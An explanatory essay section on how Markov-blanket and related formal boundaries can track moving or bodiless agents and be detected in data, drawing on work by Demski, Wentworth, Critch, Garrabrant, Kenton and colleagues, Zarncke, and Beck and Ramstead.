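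## How can a boundary follow an agent that moves or has no body?

To see whether a boundary fails once its upkeep stops, we have to track it. This is easy with a cup but harder with an animal, which can walk away and let air fill the space it occupied.

### Two places to land

In 2023 Abram Demski published an argument by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat that no Markov blanket can follow a moving agent. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, recording what is there. A grasshopper on a stone will hop left if it sees a shadow on its right, and right if it sees one on its left. The model has to cover both cases, so it includes both landing spots one second from now. In half the histories the left spot contains the grasshopper and the right contains air, and in the other half they are swapped.

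If the variables inside the boundary cover the stone now and both landing spots later, the boundary will always contain the grasshopper, but also a grasshopper-sized volume of empty air. If they cover the stone and only the left spot, the boundary will miss the grasshopper half the time. If they cover only the stone, it will lose the grasshopper at the first jump. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* argues that one must either include some empty air or miss some of the grasshopper. Further jumps make this worse. After ten hops of one pace to the left or right, the grasshopper may be in any of eleven places, and the other ten are empty.

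Waiting to see which way the agent hops doesn't help because, as Demski pointed out, whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone looks. Once you know the value of every variable, none of them gives you new information about another, so any set is trivially a blanket.

Biehl's worm raises a similar difficulty because it is absent from the dish in some histories. He addressed this by defining entities as patterns of particular values. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) then defines what it means for such a pattern to act. An entity acts if some other entity could have occupied the same cells, with the rest of the world the same, and then differed from it at the next step. If the two end up in different cells, the action is an *extent action*, and if they occupy the same cells in different states, it is a *value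 action*.

A hop is an extent action only if the present shadow doesn't completely determine it. If it does, a different hop would require a different shadow, so the grasshopper isn't acting. The grasshopper acts if the hop's direction also depends on something inside it, such as how hungry it is, but a hop decided by pure chance would count too. Biehl and Polani don't want random events to be actions, and they rely on the definition of an entity to exclude them. They say that nobody had yet worked out information-theoretic expressions for extent actions, so their approach can follow the grasshopper but doesn't measure how much information leaks past its edge.

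### Skin temperature, wherever the skin is

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that Eisenstat's argument defines a blanket too narrowly. A blanket can be any quantity calculated from the state of the world, not only a set of the model's own variables. For example, it can be the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Calculating that temperature requires finding the skin first, so it depends on every region the grasshopper might be in. But it is still a well-defined random variable, and one can ask whether the inside and outside are independent given its value. Demski accepted this and withdrew the argument.

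Critch's definition allowed for this from the start, because *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines the interior, the two parts of the boundary and the environment each as a function of the whole world state.

We can see the difference by putting the sealed sensor-and-lamp device on a trolley that runs between two bays. Each bay has separate slots for the sensor, the memory and the switch, and these slots are empty when the trolley is in the other bay. The switch also steers the trolley, which will be in the left bay at the next step if the switch is off and in the right bay if it is on.

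First let the system be whatever is in the left bay. Half the time the trolley is there, and the slots already determine what they will contain next. The other half of the time the bay is empty. The right bay then reveals whether the trolley is about to arrive, which is 1 bit, and if it is, what its memory and switch will hold, which is 2 more. So

infiltration = ½ × (1 + ½ × 2) = 1 bit.

There is also 0.25 bits of exfiltration, because a quarter of the time the trolley is about to leave, and its memory then predicts what will be in the right-hand switch slot. The device is still as well sealed as before, and these leaks appear only because the boundary is badly chosen.

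If the system is both bays together, both leaks are 0, but half of the system is air. Critch's formulas don't penalise this, so on his measure Eisenstat's argument shows only that the boundary is untidy. If the system is instead "the sensor, memory and switch, wherever they are", and the trolley's position counts as part of the environment, both leaks are again 0 and the system contains no air.

The device's position must be part of one of the four variables, because together they must cover the whole state of the world. If it belongs to the environment or to the device's perceptions, somebody could carry the device to another city without breaching its boundary. If it belongs to the device's actions, every gust of wind that nudges the trolley counts as infiltration. Neither choice matches how we think about being moved, since most people would object to being kidnapped but not to being nudged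 by the wind.

Wentworth conceded that something is still missing. He suggested that if we know which function of the state is the blanket, we presumably already know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because knowing that skin temperature belongs to a blanket doesn't tell you where the skin is. Demski is right, since the rule "read the slots in whichever bay is occupied" works without anyone knowing which bay that is. But whoever wrote the rule knew there was a device to look for, and a definition that finds boundaries unaided can't assume this.

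Searching all possible functions isn't practical either. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 subsets but 65,536 yes-or-no functions, and five have 32 subsets but over four billion functions. Programs that track moving Markov blankets in data therefore have to rule out most functions in advance.

Wentworth's reply also doesn't cover histories in which the agent doesn't exist. If a bird eats the grasshopper, "skin temperature wherever the skin is" has no value. We could add the value "none", but we would then have to decide when, as the bird eats, it starts to apply.

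The philosopher Andy Clark, who helped to invent Otto and his notebook, argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that in biological agents the blanket condition picks out neither a unique boundary nor a stationary one. He welcomes this, arguing that it supports the view that minds extend into the world. On that view, Otto's boundary would have to change shape as well as move, for example when he leaves his notebook on a bus.

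### Do the arrows survive?

Critch's definition of a boundary requires more than independence, because it distinguishes actions from perceptions by the direction of influence. In a model built from small regions of space, the physics sets that direction, since each region affects its neighbours a moment later. A quantity calculated from many regions doesn't automatically have causes and effects of its own. For example, we could raise the average temperature of a room by warming the whole room slightly or by lighting a fire in one corner. These would affect somebody sitting in that corner very differently, so "raise the average by two degrees" doesn't fully specify an intervention.

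Ordinary causal diagrams also have trouble representing a quantity alongside the quantities it is calculated from. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) give a simple proof in *Factored space models*. Let X be the temperatures of many patches of skin, Y their average, and Z a slightly unreliable reading of that average. Once you know Y, learning X doesn't help you predict Z. Once you know X, learning Y doesn't help either, because you can calculate Y from X. In a causal diagram, those two facts would imply that Z is unrelated to both X and Y, which is false, so no diagram of these variables gets all the independences right.

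*Causal abstraction* avoids this by using two diagrams, a fine one and a coarse one, and a map that translates each fine state into a coarse one. The coarse model is a good abstraction if we get the same result whether we intervene in the fine model, let it run and then translate, or translate first, make the corresponding intervention in the coarse model and let that run.

The trolley passes this test. In the coarse model, the sensor copies the weather, the memory copies the sensor, the switch copies the memory, and the position follows the switch. Setting the memory to 1 corresponds to writing 1 in the memory slot of the occupied bay, and the two models then agree about what happens next. This restores the causal arrows for the moving device, so we can say which influences go in and which go out.

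But the coarse model has no states for the results of some interventions on the fine model, such as putting a spare memory in the empty bay, or moving the switch there while leaving the sensor behind. Someone therefore has to decide which interventions the coarse model must match. That seems acceptable, since a theory of agents needn't cover every arrangement of their parts. A more serious limitation is that causal abstraction can check a proposed coarse model but doesn't supply one, so it answers the worry about arrows but not the worry about finding the agent.

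### Parts and factors

Garrabrant's distinction between dividing the world's objects into parts and factoring its states allows for agents that have no location. A world of two coins on a table has four states: both heads, both tails, and two with one of each. There is only one way to divide the objects in two, with one coin on each side.

To factor the states of two coins into two factors, we need two questions such that every pair of answers picks out exactly one state. Any two of these three questions will do: "Is the first coin heads?", "Is the second coin heads?" and "Do the coins match?" Whether the coins match is a property of the world, but it isn't located at any particular spot on the table. In Daniel Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant compares a factorisation to a choice of coordinates. The factorisation determines which properties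 are basic and which we build out of others.

*Boundaries vs Frames* points out that every division of objects gives a factorisation, but many factorisations don't come from objects. Defining a boundary for a gene, meme or algorithm requires the more general kind. A folk song, for example, exists in thousands of heads and on many sheets of paper, and survives the loss of any one of them. "How does the third line go?" is a question about the state of the world, rather like whether the coins match. Garrabrant expects such informational organisms to become more powerful relative to physical ones, and wants a theory of boundaries that covers both.

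A song is harder to factor out than a coin, though. When singers disagree about the third line, somebody has to choose which version counts. A factor must also combine freely with every state of the rest of the world, and a song can't do that, because it has no third line in a world where nobody has ever sung.

Factoring also makes it too easy to find independence. The fair coin and its unreliable photograph share 0.53 bits, but if we replace the question "What does the photograph show?" with "Is the photograph right?", the answer is independent of the coin. Together, the coin and this answer still describe everything. Relabelling the wall of the closed room as a sense organ raises the same difficulty, and solving it requires some restriction on which questions are allowed. Garrabrant once hoped to discover a single true factorisation of the world, but in *Boundaries vs Frames* he says he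 no longer expects things to be that simple.

*Factored space models* gives the most developed version of his mathematics. The factors are independent sources of randomness, and every other variable is a function of them. A variable's *history*, in the paper's sense, is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Garrabrant and colleagues call two variables *structurally independent* if their histories don't overlap. They prove that this happens exactly when the variables are independent under every possible choice of probabilities for the factors. In the example with two coins, the first coin and "Do the coins match?" are independent when both coins are fair, but that is an accident of the probabilities. If the second coin lands heads nine times in ten, they share 0.53 bits. (The paper biases the first coin instead, which by itself would leave them independent.)

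The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, which a blanket requires. For example, if we know that two coins match, we can work out either one from the other, so each coin's history given that knowledge includes both coins.

This theory treats "the memory, wherever it is" like any other variable. For the device on the trolley, the factors are the daily weather tosses. The memory depends only on the toss it currently stores. The contents of the left-hand memory slot depend on two tosses, because an earlier toss decided which bay the trolley is in now. The quantity that follows the device therefore has a simpler history than the fixed region, which is some reason to prefer it.

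But structural independence is all or nothing. A stray wire that acts once in a million steps adds the weather to the memory's history, just as a wire that always acts would. Soft boundaries need a measure of how much information gets through, and histories alone don't provide one. Before accepting Wentworth's reply, Demski also doubted that Garrabrant's frameworks could follow a grasshopper, though he saw no fundamental reason why some mathematical structure couldn't.

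### Borders that belong to both sides

Garrabrant calls a boundary *thin* if everything is either inside or outside, and *thick* if the two overlap, as in his example of the border between the United States and Canada. Suppose there are three coins in a row, and the inside is the first two and the outside is the last two. Each side has four states. Two separate sides would have sixteen combinations, but these share the middle coin, so only eight are possible. Once we know the state of the middle coin, each side has two states left, and all four combinations are possible.

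Garrabrant states this in terms of what is possible, without using probabilities. He adds that if the boundary is whatever makes the agent independent of its surroundings, the history of the agent's development may have to count as part of the boundary. This is the same remedy as for the memory and the ledger, and it makes the boundary extend over time as well as space.

Critch's four variables cannot overlap, so he would have to assign the middle coin to the boundary alone. This is only a difference in bookkeeping for three coins, but it matters more when both sides share a decision rather than a coin.

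### Doing without a clock

Critch's formulas rely on a single clock for the whole world. He leaves out relativity, which doesn't allow such a clock because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. The length of a tick also causes problems, as we saw when the sealed device seemed to leak at every second step.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) calls the single global clock "clearly inadequate". He prefers a *partial order* of causes, in which an event comes before any event it can influence, and many pairs of events have no order. If two people on different continents each boil an egg, and neither affects the other, it doesn't matter who finished first.

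A partial order would suit the sealed device. The weather toss comes before the sensor reading, which comes before the stored memory, regardless of how often anyone observes the device. A leak would be a chain of causes that reaches the memory without passing through the sensor. It is less clear what would replace Critch's bit counts, because they refer to "the next state", which doesn't exist without a clock.

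Garrabrant wants to go further and avoid placing agents in a pre-existing time. In *Factored space models*, one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. Oddly, this can put one variable before another even when both describe the same instant. The trolley's memory comes before the contents of the left-hand memory slot because one toss determines the memory, while the slot's contents depend on that toss and another. More generally, a coarse description of something never comes later than a detailed one.

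He finds this useful because agents predict things, including themselves. A chess player's expectation of what will happen affects her move, which affects what happens. If the expectation is a copy of the future, the causes run in a circle. Garrabrant told Filan that the circle may disappear if we treat the expectation as a coarse version of the future, which can come earlier than the detailed version. An agent's prediction of itself has to be coarse anyway, because it must fit inside the agent.

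Newcomb's problem shows how far this order can differ from order in time. A very reliable predictor called Omega lets you take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Omega has put a lot of money in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Omega makes its prediction before you choose. Garrabrant suggests that if Omega is always right, a single variable, "what you do", influences both how Omega filled the box and which boxes you take.

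Dalrymple thinks Garrabrant's approach to time is better than his own and may be necessary, but says it makes boundaries even harder to define. A partial order seems more practical for grasshoppers and trolleys. Even Garrabrant says that simple notions of time are better than nothing if they lead to something interesting about boundaries.

### Two copies of one program

Critch lists the twin prisoner's dilemma among the problems he hopes boundaries will help to solve. Two robots in separate rooms run the same program with the same memories, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $2 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

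If we draw the boundary around one robot, the other robot is part of its environment. Defecting earns the robot a dollar more whatever the other does, so it should defect. But its copy will reason the same way, so both will end up with $1. If we instead draw the boundary around the program, wherever it is running, the only possible results are $2 each or $1 each, so the program should cooperate.

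Critch's measure favours the first boundary. Suppose each robot's memory already contains its choice, and an observer thinks the program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The observer could predict one robot's action from the other robot's memory, but could predict it just as well from the first robot's own memory. The other robot's memory adds no information, so the infiltration is 0, and by the same reasoning so is the exfiltration. Both robots therefore have perfect boundaries by this measure, even though their actions share a full bit of information.

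That shared bit also depends on what the observer has worked out. Someone who has run the program knows what both robots will do, so for that person there is no uncertainty and the mutual information is 0. But the robots are still just as closely linked. To measure that link in bits, we have to assign probabilities to the result of a calculation, even though the result is already fixed. Garrabrant counts this problem, known as *logical uncertainty*, among those that arise when we extend ideas about physical organisms to informational ones.

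*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, uses the second boundary. As Critch describes it, an agent that reasons this way considers every part of the world running the same function to be "itself". He objects that this only moves the problem, because two programs still have to recognise that they are running the same function. To do that, they need boundaries in an abstract space of algorithms that separate a program's inputs and outputs from its internal workings.

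The difficulty is clearest for near-copies. Suppose the two programs make the same choice with probability r, and that this stays true whatever either decides. Cooperating is then worth 2r dollars on average and defecting is worth 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better when r is above 3/4. If each choice is equally likely overall, programs that match three times in four share 0.19 bits. But programs that match only one time in four also share 0.19 bits, and they should defect. So shared bits alone can't determine whether to treat the other program as oneself. Nor does agreement alone justify treating r as fixed. Two strangers may choose the same thing because they read the same newspaper, but one could change her mind without affecting the other's choice.

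Two things are exact copies only at some level of description. Garrabrant told Filan that if two variables are copies, there is no point in asking which of them a third variable depends on, because they contain the same information. But he also said that two calculators count as copies only relative to a high-level model, since they stop agreeing if someone pours coffee into one of them.

The number of agents seems to depend on what we want to explain. If we want to know why both robots cooperated, there is one agent, the program that made the choice. If one robot's battery is running down, there are two agents, and only one needs charging. Thick boundaries can accommodate both descriptions. Given the program's choice, the robots are independent, so that choice is the overlap between them. Each robot therefore shares its decision with the other, even though the decision might seem to be the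 part that is most its own.

### Agreeing on words

In April 2024, mathematicians and AI researchers met for a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes how some of them listed the words and symbols from a talk on control theory and found that each person had been translating them into a different mathematical framework. The participants kept having to negotiate what "system" and "dynamics" meant.

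They proposed some definitions from a branch of mathematics that describes how systems fit together. An *interface* is a type of connection, like the shape of a plug. A *system* is anything that has a given interface. An *interaction* is a way of combining several interfaces into one, which also combines the systems behind them into a larger system. These definitions don't mention space, so they could apply to a song as well as to a grasshopper. But systems defined this way affect one another only through their interfaces, so the stray wire would have to be part of the device's interface and would no longer be a leak.

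Evan Miyazono, one of the organisers, also came away wanting separate words for two things people call boundaries. One is the edge between an agent's body and its surroundings. The other is the limit of the conditions in which the agent does well, such as the temperatures a grasshopper can survive.

The workshop didn't produce a formula for the boundary of a moving or bodiless agent. Topos Institute lists several ideas the group still had to define, including "time" and "part of the system".

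## How could a boundary be found in data?

Even with agreed definitions, someone with an unlabeled recording of every variable in a simulated world would still have to work out which variables make up an agent. She could try many divisions of the variables and keep those that leak least. But the leaks depend on the history distribution (the probabilities assigned to everything that might have happened), and in a world where little happens, the boundaries may never be tested.

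### In an empty world, everything looks sealed

A researcher who writes as Dalcy raised this problem in 2024, while withdrawing an earlier proposal. Dalcy's example was a glider in Lenia, an artificial world like the Game of Life but with smoothly varying cells. A glider is a pattern that keeps its shape as it moves. We feel that it has a boundary because it would survive many of the things that could happen to it, such as being hit by a bullet. But suppose we calculate the leaks from histories in which the world contains only a glider drifting in a random direction. Many arbitrary ways of dividing up this world will also leak very little, including some unrelated to the glider, because there is hardly ever anything outside that could get in.

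In the sensor-and-lamp device, for example, permanently sunny weather reduces infiltration (the leak inward) and every other bit count to 0, even if the stray wire acts half the time (q = 0.5). This happens because the weather, sensor, memory, switch and lamp all settle on "sun" within four steps and never change again. There are 240 ways to divide these five variables among the interior, the two parts of the boundary and the environment so that each gets at least one. All 240 give perfect boundaries, including those that put the weather inside and the memory outside.

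Now suppose somebody reaches in and makes it rain for one step. The sensor still shows sun, but half the time the wire copies the rain into the memory. If a fair coin decides whether to make it rain, the memory's next state carries

h(1/4) − ½ = 0.31 bits

about the coin. That is exactly the infiltration the device had when the weather was a fresh coin flip at every step. The wire was there all along, and observation could not reveal it because it never had anything new to carry.

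If the weather changes at only one step in a thousand, the infiltration is about 0.005 bits, a sixtieth of what it was in changeable weather, even though the wire is the same. Infiltration therefore depends on both how open the wall is and how much changes outside. That combined measure suits some purposes but not others. A dock worker can ignore a hole in a ship's hull while the ship is in dry dock, because no water comes in, but someone buying the ship needs to know about the hole.

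Dalcy's first remedy was to use richer histories, in which the glider meets bullets and other patterns. But someone then has to choose what it meets and how often. Starting conditions arranged so precisely that the whole world decays into noise, for instance, should not get much weight. Dalcy suggested taking the probabilities from the stable mechanisms of the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a limited supply of food. Anyone who knows the mechanisms can also use them directly, by changing one thing and seeing what else changes.

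This replaces one choice with another, because the experimenter must decide which changes to make. If the coin that brings rain is heavily biased, the count falls again. We can avoid this by taking the highest count over all possible biases, which engineers call the *capacity* of a channel. For the wire it is 0.32 bits, whatever the climate. But capacity is a poor measure for organisms if every intervention is allowed, since a surgeon can alter any brain and no skull would count as a boundary. So we need a list of interventions that the world might plausibly carry out. Such a list still seems easier to agree on than a probability for every history, because we only have to judge what can happen, not how often.

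### A mouse that adapts to the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to look for agents themselves. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe doesn't, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

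The smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It heads left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times in ten. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse heads right.

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each one with a *mechanism variable*, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is. The mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on the right. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

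The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables. Vary one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms. Here the decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese. If the cheese is usually on the left, or if the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it does better to head left.
2. For each arrow into the decision rule, stop the variable at the other end from affecting anything further, and see whether the rule still responds. If the cheese appears without regard to where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so that arrow goes. The arrow from the cheese stays, because in this model getting the cheese has no further effects to remove.
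3. Stop the mouse's choice from affecting anything, and see whether the rule stops responding. It does, because no rule is now better than any other.
4. Keep the arrows that survive the second step and vanish in the third. Each runs from something an agent wants to something it decides. Decisions and goals linked by such arrows belong to the same agent.

The algorithm identifies the choice as a decision, the cheese as its goal, and position as only a means, without anyone specifying in advance that there was a mouse. Kenton and colleagues prove that the answer is always correct under five assumptions. These include the assumptions that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way, that they break ties consistently, and that the experimenter can impose any fixed relation between a variable and its causes. A real mouse would need many trials to discover that the ice had changed,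 and the experimenter would have to wait until it had finished learning.

The test separates agents from things that merely have good boundaries. If we rewire the lamp so that it lights when the switch is off, the sealed device behaves as before, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat also fails the test. If its heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of reinforcement learning, because training adapts to a changed world but the trained program, once frozen, generally doesn't.

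This is a sensible account of where a thermostat gets its apparent purpose, but it makes the agent's boundary hard to place because the agent now includes people whose work may have ended before the thermostat was installed.

### What the mouse's diagram leaves out

The results also depend on which variables are in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If we leave out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes its goal. If we leave out the mouse's choice but keep its position, the position becomes the decision, as though the ice were part of the mouse. They sensibly advise choosing variables that one can clearly measure and change, but this assumes that somebody has already described the world as a short list of meaningful quantities.

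The number of agents can also depend on how many variables the model includes. One common design in reinforcement learning has an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. With all the variables included, the algorithm finds two agents. The actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice, and the critic's goal is to give accurate advice. With fewer variables, a model with one agent whose goal is reward is also accurate. But a human and a robot that share a single goal count as one agent even in the detailed model, because the algorithm tells agents apart by their goals. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to fix it. A married couple saving for a house would count as one agent for the same reason.

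*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds the objection that whether a system counts as an agent depends on how one draws the model. An example with the same causal structure as the mouse contains an agent only if the diagram includes mechanism variables, though the model is essentially the same without them. The paper instead uses ordinary causal diagrams and measures the degree to which assuming a goal helps predict behaviour. This fits the idea, also behind soft boundaries, that agency is a matter of degree.

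The mouse's diagram shows what it decides, what it wants and what information it uses, but not which parts of the world are inside the mouse. If the mouse could feel the position of the cheese through its skull, the diagram would show another arrow into its decision, of the same kind as the arrow from its eyes. So we can use adaptation to detect that an agent is present and roughly what it controls, but we would still have to intervene on the parts to find where its skin is and how much information leaks through it.

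### Flipping one cell at a time

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) do something close to this in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They divide a world into an inside and an outside, let a fair coin decide whether to flip a single cell, and calculate how many bits of information the later state of another cell carries about the coin. In a world without randomness, the score is 1 bit if the flip changes the other cell and 0 if it doesn't. In a permanently sunny world, the score for the weather's effect on the memory is the 0.31 bits calculated above, so this method detects the wire even when the outside doesn't vary.

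Averaging over many cells and moments gives three scores between 0 and 1, which measure how much influence goes out, how much comes in, and how much of the effect of a flip inside the system remains there later. The third score should not count effects that leave the system and come back, so LuValle and colleagues reset the whole environment at every step to what it would have been without the flip.

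Their test worlds are rings of 210 cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Ten cells form the inside and follow one rule, and the other 200 follow another. They ran 2,000 pairs of rules from 16 random starts each. After 64 steps they flipped cells inside and just outside the boundary, then followed the effects for 32 steps. They added the outward and inward scores and multiplied the sum by the third score. The result was above zero for 1,625 pairs. Influence mostly came in for 900 of those pairs and mostly went out for the other 725.

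These numbers describe how influence crosses a boundary that the researchers drew, but they don't show that the boundary was well placed. LuValle and colleagues say that their method doesn't infer the boundary. In one world, widening the inside from 6 cells to 20 changed the balance of influence from mostly inward to mostly outward, although it also changed which rule some of the cells followed. The researchers propose that a real individual's scores should stay similar across a range of plausible boundaries, but they haven't measured this. They also recognize that similar scores wouldn't be enough to identify an individual, since an inert lump would score the same however one divided it.

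The inward score also can't separate perception from infiltration, because it counts everything that comes in, by any route. To separate them, one would have to mark some cells as the passive part and hold them fixed while flipping cells beyond them. The paper's method of resetting the environment shows that this kind of control is practical in a simulation.

LuValle and colleagues also connect the information that crosses the boundary to a controller's success at a task. Suppose a controller faces a random challenge with two possible values, and its response must match the challenge. They prove that if the challenge can affect the response only through the controller's memory and action, then succeeding more often than chance requires information to pass from the challenge to the memory, from the memory to the action and from the action to the response. But the amount of information doesn't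 determine whether the controller succeeds. They compare two controllers with the same error rates of 10%, 5% and 10% at these three links. The one that acts on what it remembers succeeds 78.8% of the time, while the one that does the opposite succeeds 21.2% of the time, even though the two have identical scores on every information measure they use.

### Watching without touching

In most systems, nobody can change the variables one at a time. An astronomer can't experiment on a galaxy, and a regulator may have only the logs of a computer network. Kenton and colleagues leave discovering agents from observation alone to future work. Gunnar Zarncke, who runs a German nonprofit for AI alignment research, attempted this in December 2025 with the program Unsupervised Agent Discovery.

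The program takes a table of unlabelled variables recorded over time and discards those that hardly ever change. It then groups the rest into clusters of variables that share a lot of mutual information. Next it tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, up to a tolerance ε. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer, larger clusters. Once the clusters pass, it sorts the variables in each into sensory, active and internal, and counts everything else as external.

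Zarncke tried the program on simulated agents, which were simple controllers in a simple shared environment. When agents interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one. He points out that such agents aren't independent, so a strict test with a small ε should merge them. But a larger ε doesn't obviously help, because two people in conversation may exchange more bits than some parts of one person's body do. The two people are separate because their exchange goes through eyes, ears and mouths. The program would need to identify those channels before choosing the clusters, but it identifies them last.

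A row of solar panels caused a different failure. The panels were some distance apart, but all responded to sunlight in the same way, so their internal states and outputs always matched. The program counted them as a single agent, and the blanket test confirmed it. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense. It does fit the recording, in which nothing distinguishes one panel from another, but it is wrong about the panels themselves, because covering one would not affect the others. Two robots running the same program in separate rooms would probably also be counted as one agent, whereas Critch's measure gave each of them a perfect boundary.

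The blanket test can also miss leaks. Zarncke's condition requires the cluster's next interior and the next environment to be independent, given the cluster's present state. The sensor-and-lamp device with a wire that always acts (q = 1) passes with a tolerance of zero, although its infiltration is 1 bit. The memory's next state copies the present weather, but the next weather is a fresh coin flip, and the lamp's next state copies the switch, which the test treats as known. The next interior therefore shares no information with the next environment. The test also misses the onlooker who copies the memory.

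This test detects a leak only if the information that leaked in also leaves a trace outside one step later. If the weather changed at only one step in ten, the infiltration would be 0.47 bits, but the test would detect 0.21 bits. Testing for infiltration and exfiltration directly would avoid this problem and require no additional data.

Clustering could run into trouble even sooner, because at any one moment the sensor, memory and switch of the sealed device hold the results of three different coin tosses and share no information. A program would have to compare variables at different times to detect that they belong together.

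Zarncke also notes that the program needs a lot of data and will go wrong if an agent changes its behaviour during the recording. An unrecorded variable may be the common cause of two others and make separate things look connected. This worries him most for systems built on large language models, which can be spread over many computers and depend on human operators. The calculation also grows very fast with the number of variables. He takes some comfort in the fact that people learn to pick out agents in complicated scenes, which means it must be possible somehow. But people poke things to see whether they react, and Zarncke himself mentions intervening as a promising way to work out what causes what.

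The project is continuing. Its aims include giving regulators a way to detect agents without relying on what the designers say about them, according to *Gunnar Zarncke*, a 2026 Foresight Institute page on the work.

### When merging is the right answer

A group can be an agent even when its members are agents too, so a merged cluster isn't always an error. *What the flock knows that the birds do not* (Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo, 2025) simulates 100 birds, each of which infers its own heading from the headings of its neighbours. Within a few steps, many of the birds are flying the same way. The paper then draws a Markov blanket around this flock, treating some birds as its senses, some as its actions, some as its interior and the rest as outside it.

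They also introduced a predator at random places, once at step 5, when the birds were still disorganised, and again at step 35. Birds that sensed it fled in random directions and spread their alarm to their neighbours. Across several hundred runs, the large flock at step 35 lost its alignment sooner after the predator appeared than the early birds did, even though alarm spread from bird to bird in the same way both times. Maisto and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the flock passes information more efficiently. A simpler possibility is that a well-aligned flock has more order to lose, so the first few birds to panic visibly reduce its alignment at once.

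Maisto and colleagues count the flock as an agent in addition to the birds. A program that must put each variable in exactly one cluster can return either 100 birds or one flock, but not both.

### Labels that move with the object

A fixed cluster of variables also can't follow an agent that moves, since the grasshopper's landing spot contains air half the time. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents the most developed program for dealing with this. Beck and Ramstead work within Friston's tradition but complain that its literature usually takes the blanket as given and offers little guidance on how to find one.

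The program starts with measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. It models these measurements using three hidden summaries, each made up of one or more numbers, which describe an object's environment, boundary and interior. At every moment, each element has a label that assigns it to the environment, boundary or interior, and its measurements depend only on the summary for that label.

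The summaries change according to

(s′, b′, z′) = A(s, b, z) + constant + noise,

where s is the environment, b the boundary, z the interior, and A is a table of numbers that sets how strongly each affects the others. The entries linking s directly with z are fixed at zero, so the environment and the interior can affect each other only through the boundary. The labels can change too, but an element can't go straight from interior to environment. It has to belong to the boundary in between.

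This is a practical version of Wentworth's "skin temperature, wherever the skin is". The boundary's summary persists as elements join and leave the boundary, so a flame can travel along a fuse and remain the same object.

Since nobody knows the labels or the summaries beforehand, the program guesses one, uses it to improve its estimate of the other, and repeats. This avoids trying every possible labelling.

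Beck and Ramstead accept that almost everything has a blanket, as Pearson's empty disks of fluid did, so they need another principle to choose among blankets. They prefer the division that gives the simplest good description of how the whole system changes. They don't claim that the chosen objects have any special metaphysical status. In their view, the label "proton" is useful because someone who knows a particle is a proton can predict its behavior without thinking about what goes on inside it.

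### Four simulated tests

The program's first test was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and the one at the far end flies off. An older method, which finds a fixed blanket from the forces between the balls, always picked an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new program most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls as the environment. Balls became the boundary only at the instant of a collision, so most of the time the boundary had no physical parts. The second most common labelling made the resting balls the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other.

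Beck and Ramstead note that people also see the cradle in these two ways, which supports the program as a model of perception. But the two answers differ on which balls are the boundary, and nothing in the physics of the cradle makes one of them correct.

The second test was a burning fuse, with temperature, fuel and oxygen supply recorded at 200 points over 200 simulated burns. In its best solutions, the program labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. This is a success, because critics had cited flames as something no Markov blanket could describe. On some runs, though, the program labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object. Oddly, even in the best solutions, the environment's summary tracked the flame's position best, while the interior's summary tracked only the heat released.

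The third system was the Lorenz attractor, a set of equations whose solution traces two loops, circling one for a while and then switching unpredictably to the other. The program labelled the single moving point "object" on the left loop, "environment" on the right loop and "boundary" in between. These labels are a fair way to describe a system that switches between two kinds of behaviour, but they have little to do with where a thing ends, because they all apply to the same point at different times.

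The last test came closest to biology. In Particle Lenia, particles that attract and repel one another gather from a random soup into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows whip-like arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed the program up to 11 objects, and it used five: the original soup, the simple membrane, the membrane with arms, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. It distinguished the parts well, but it labeled the membrane as a new object when the arms grew, and the nucleus as a new object when it tightened, even though each was the same structure after a change. Eight particles that wandered between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

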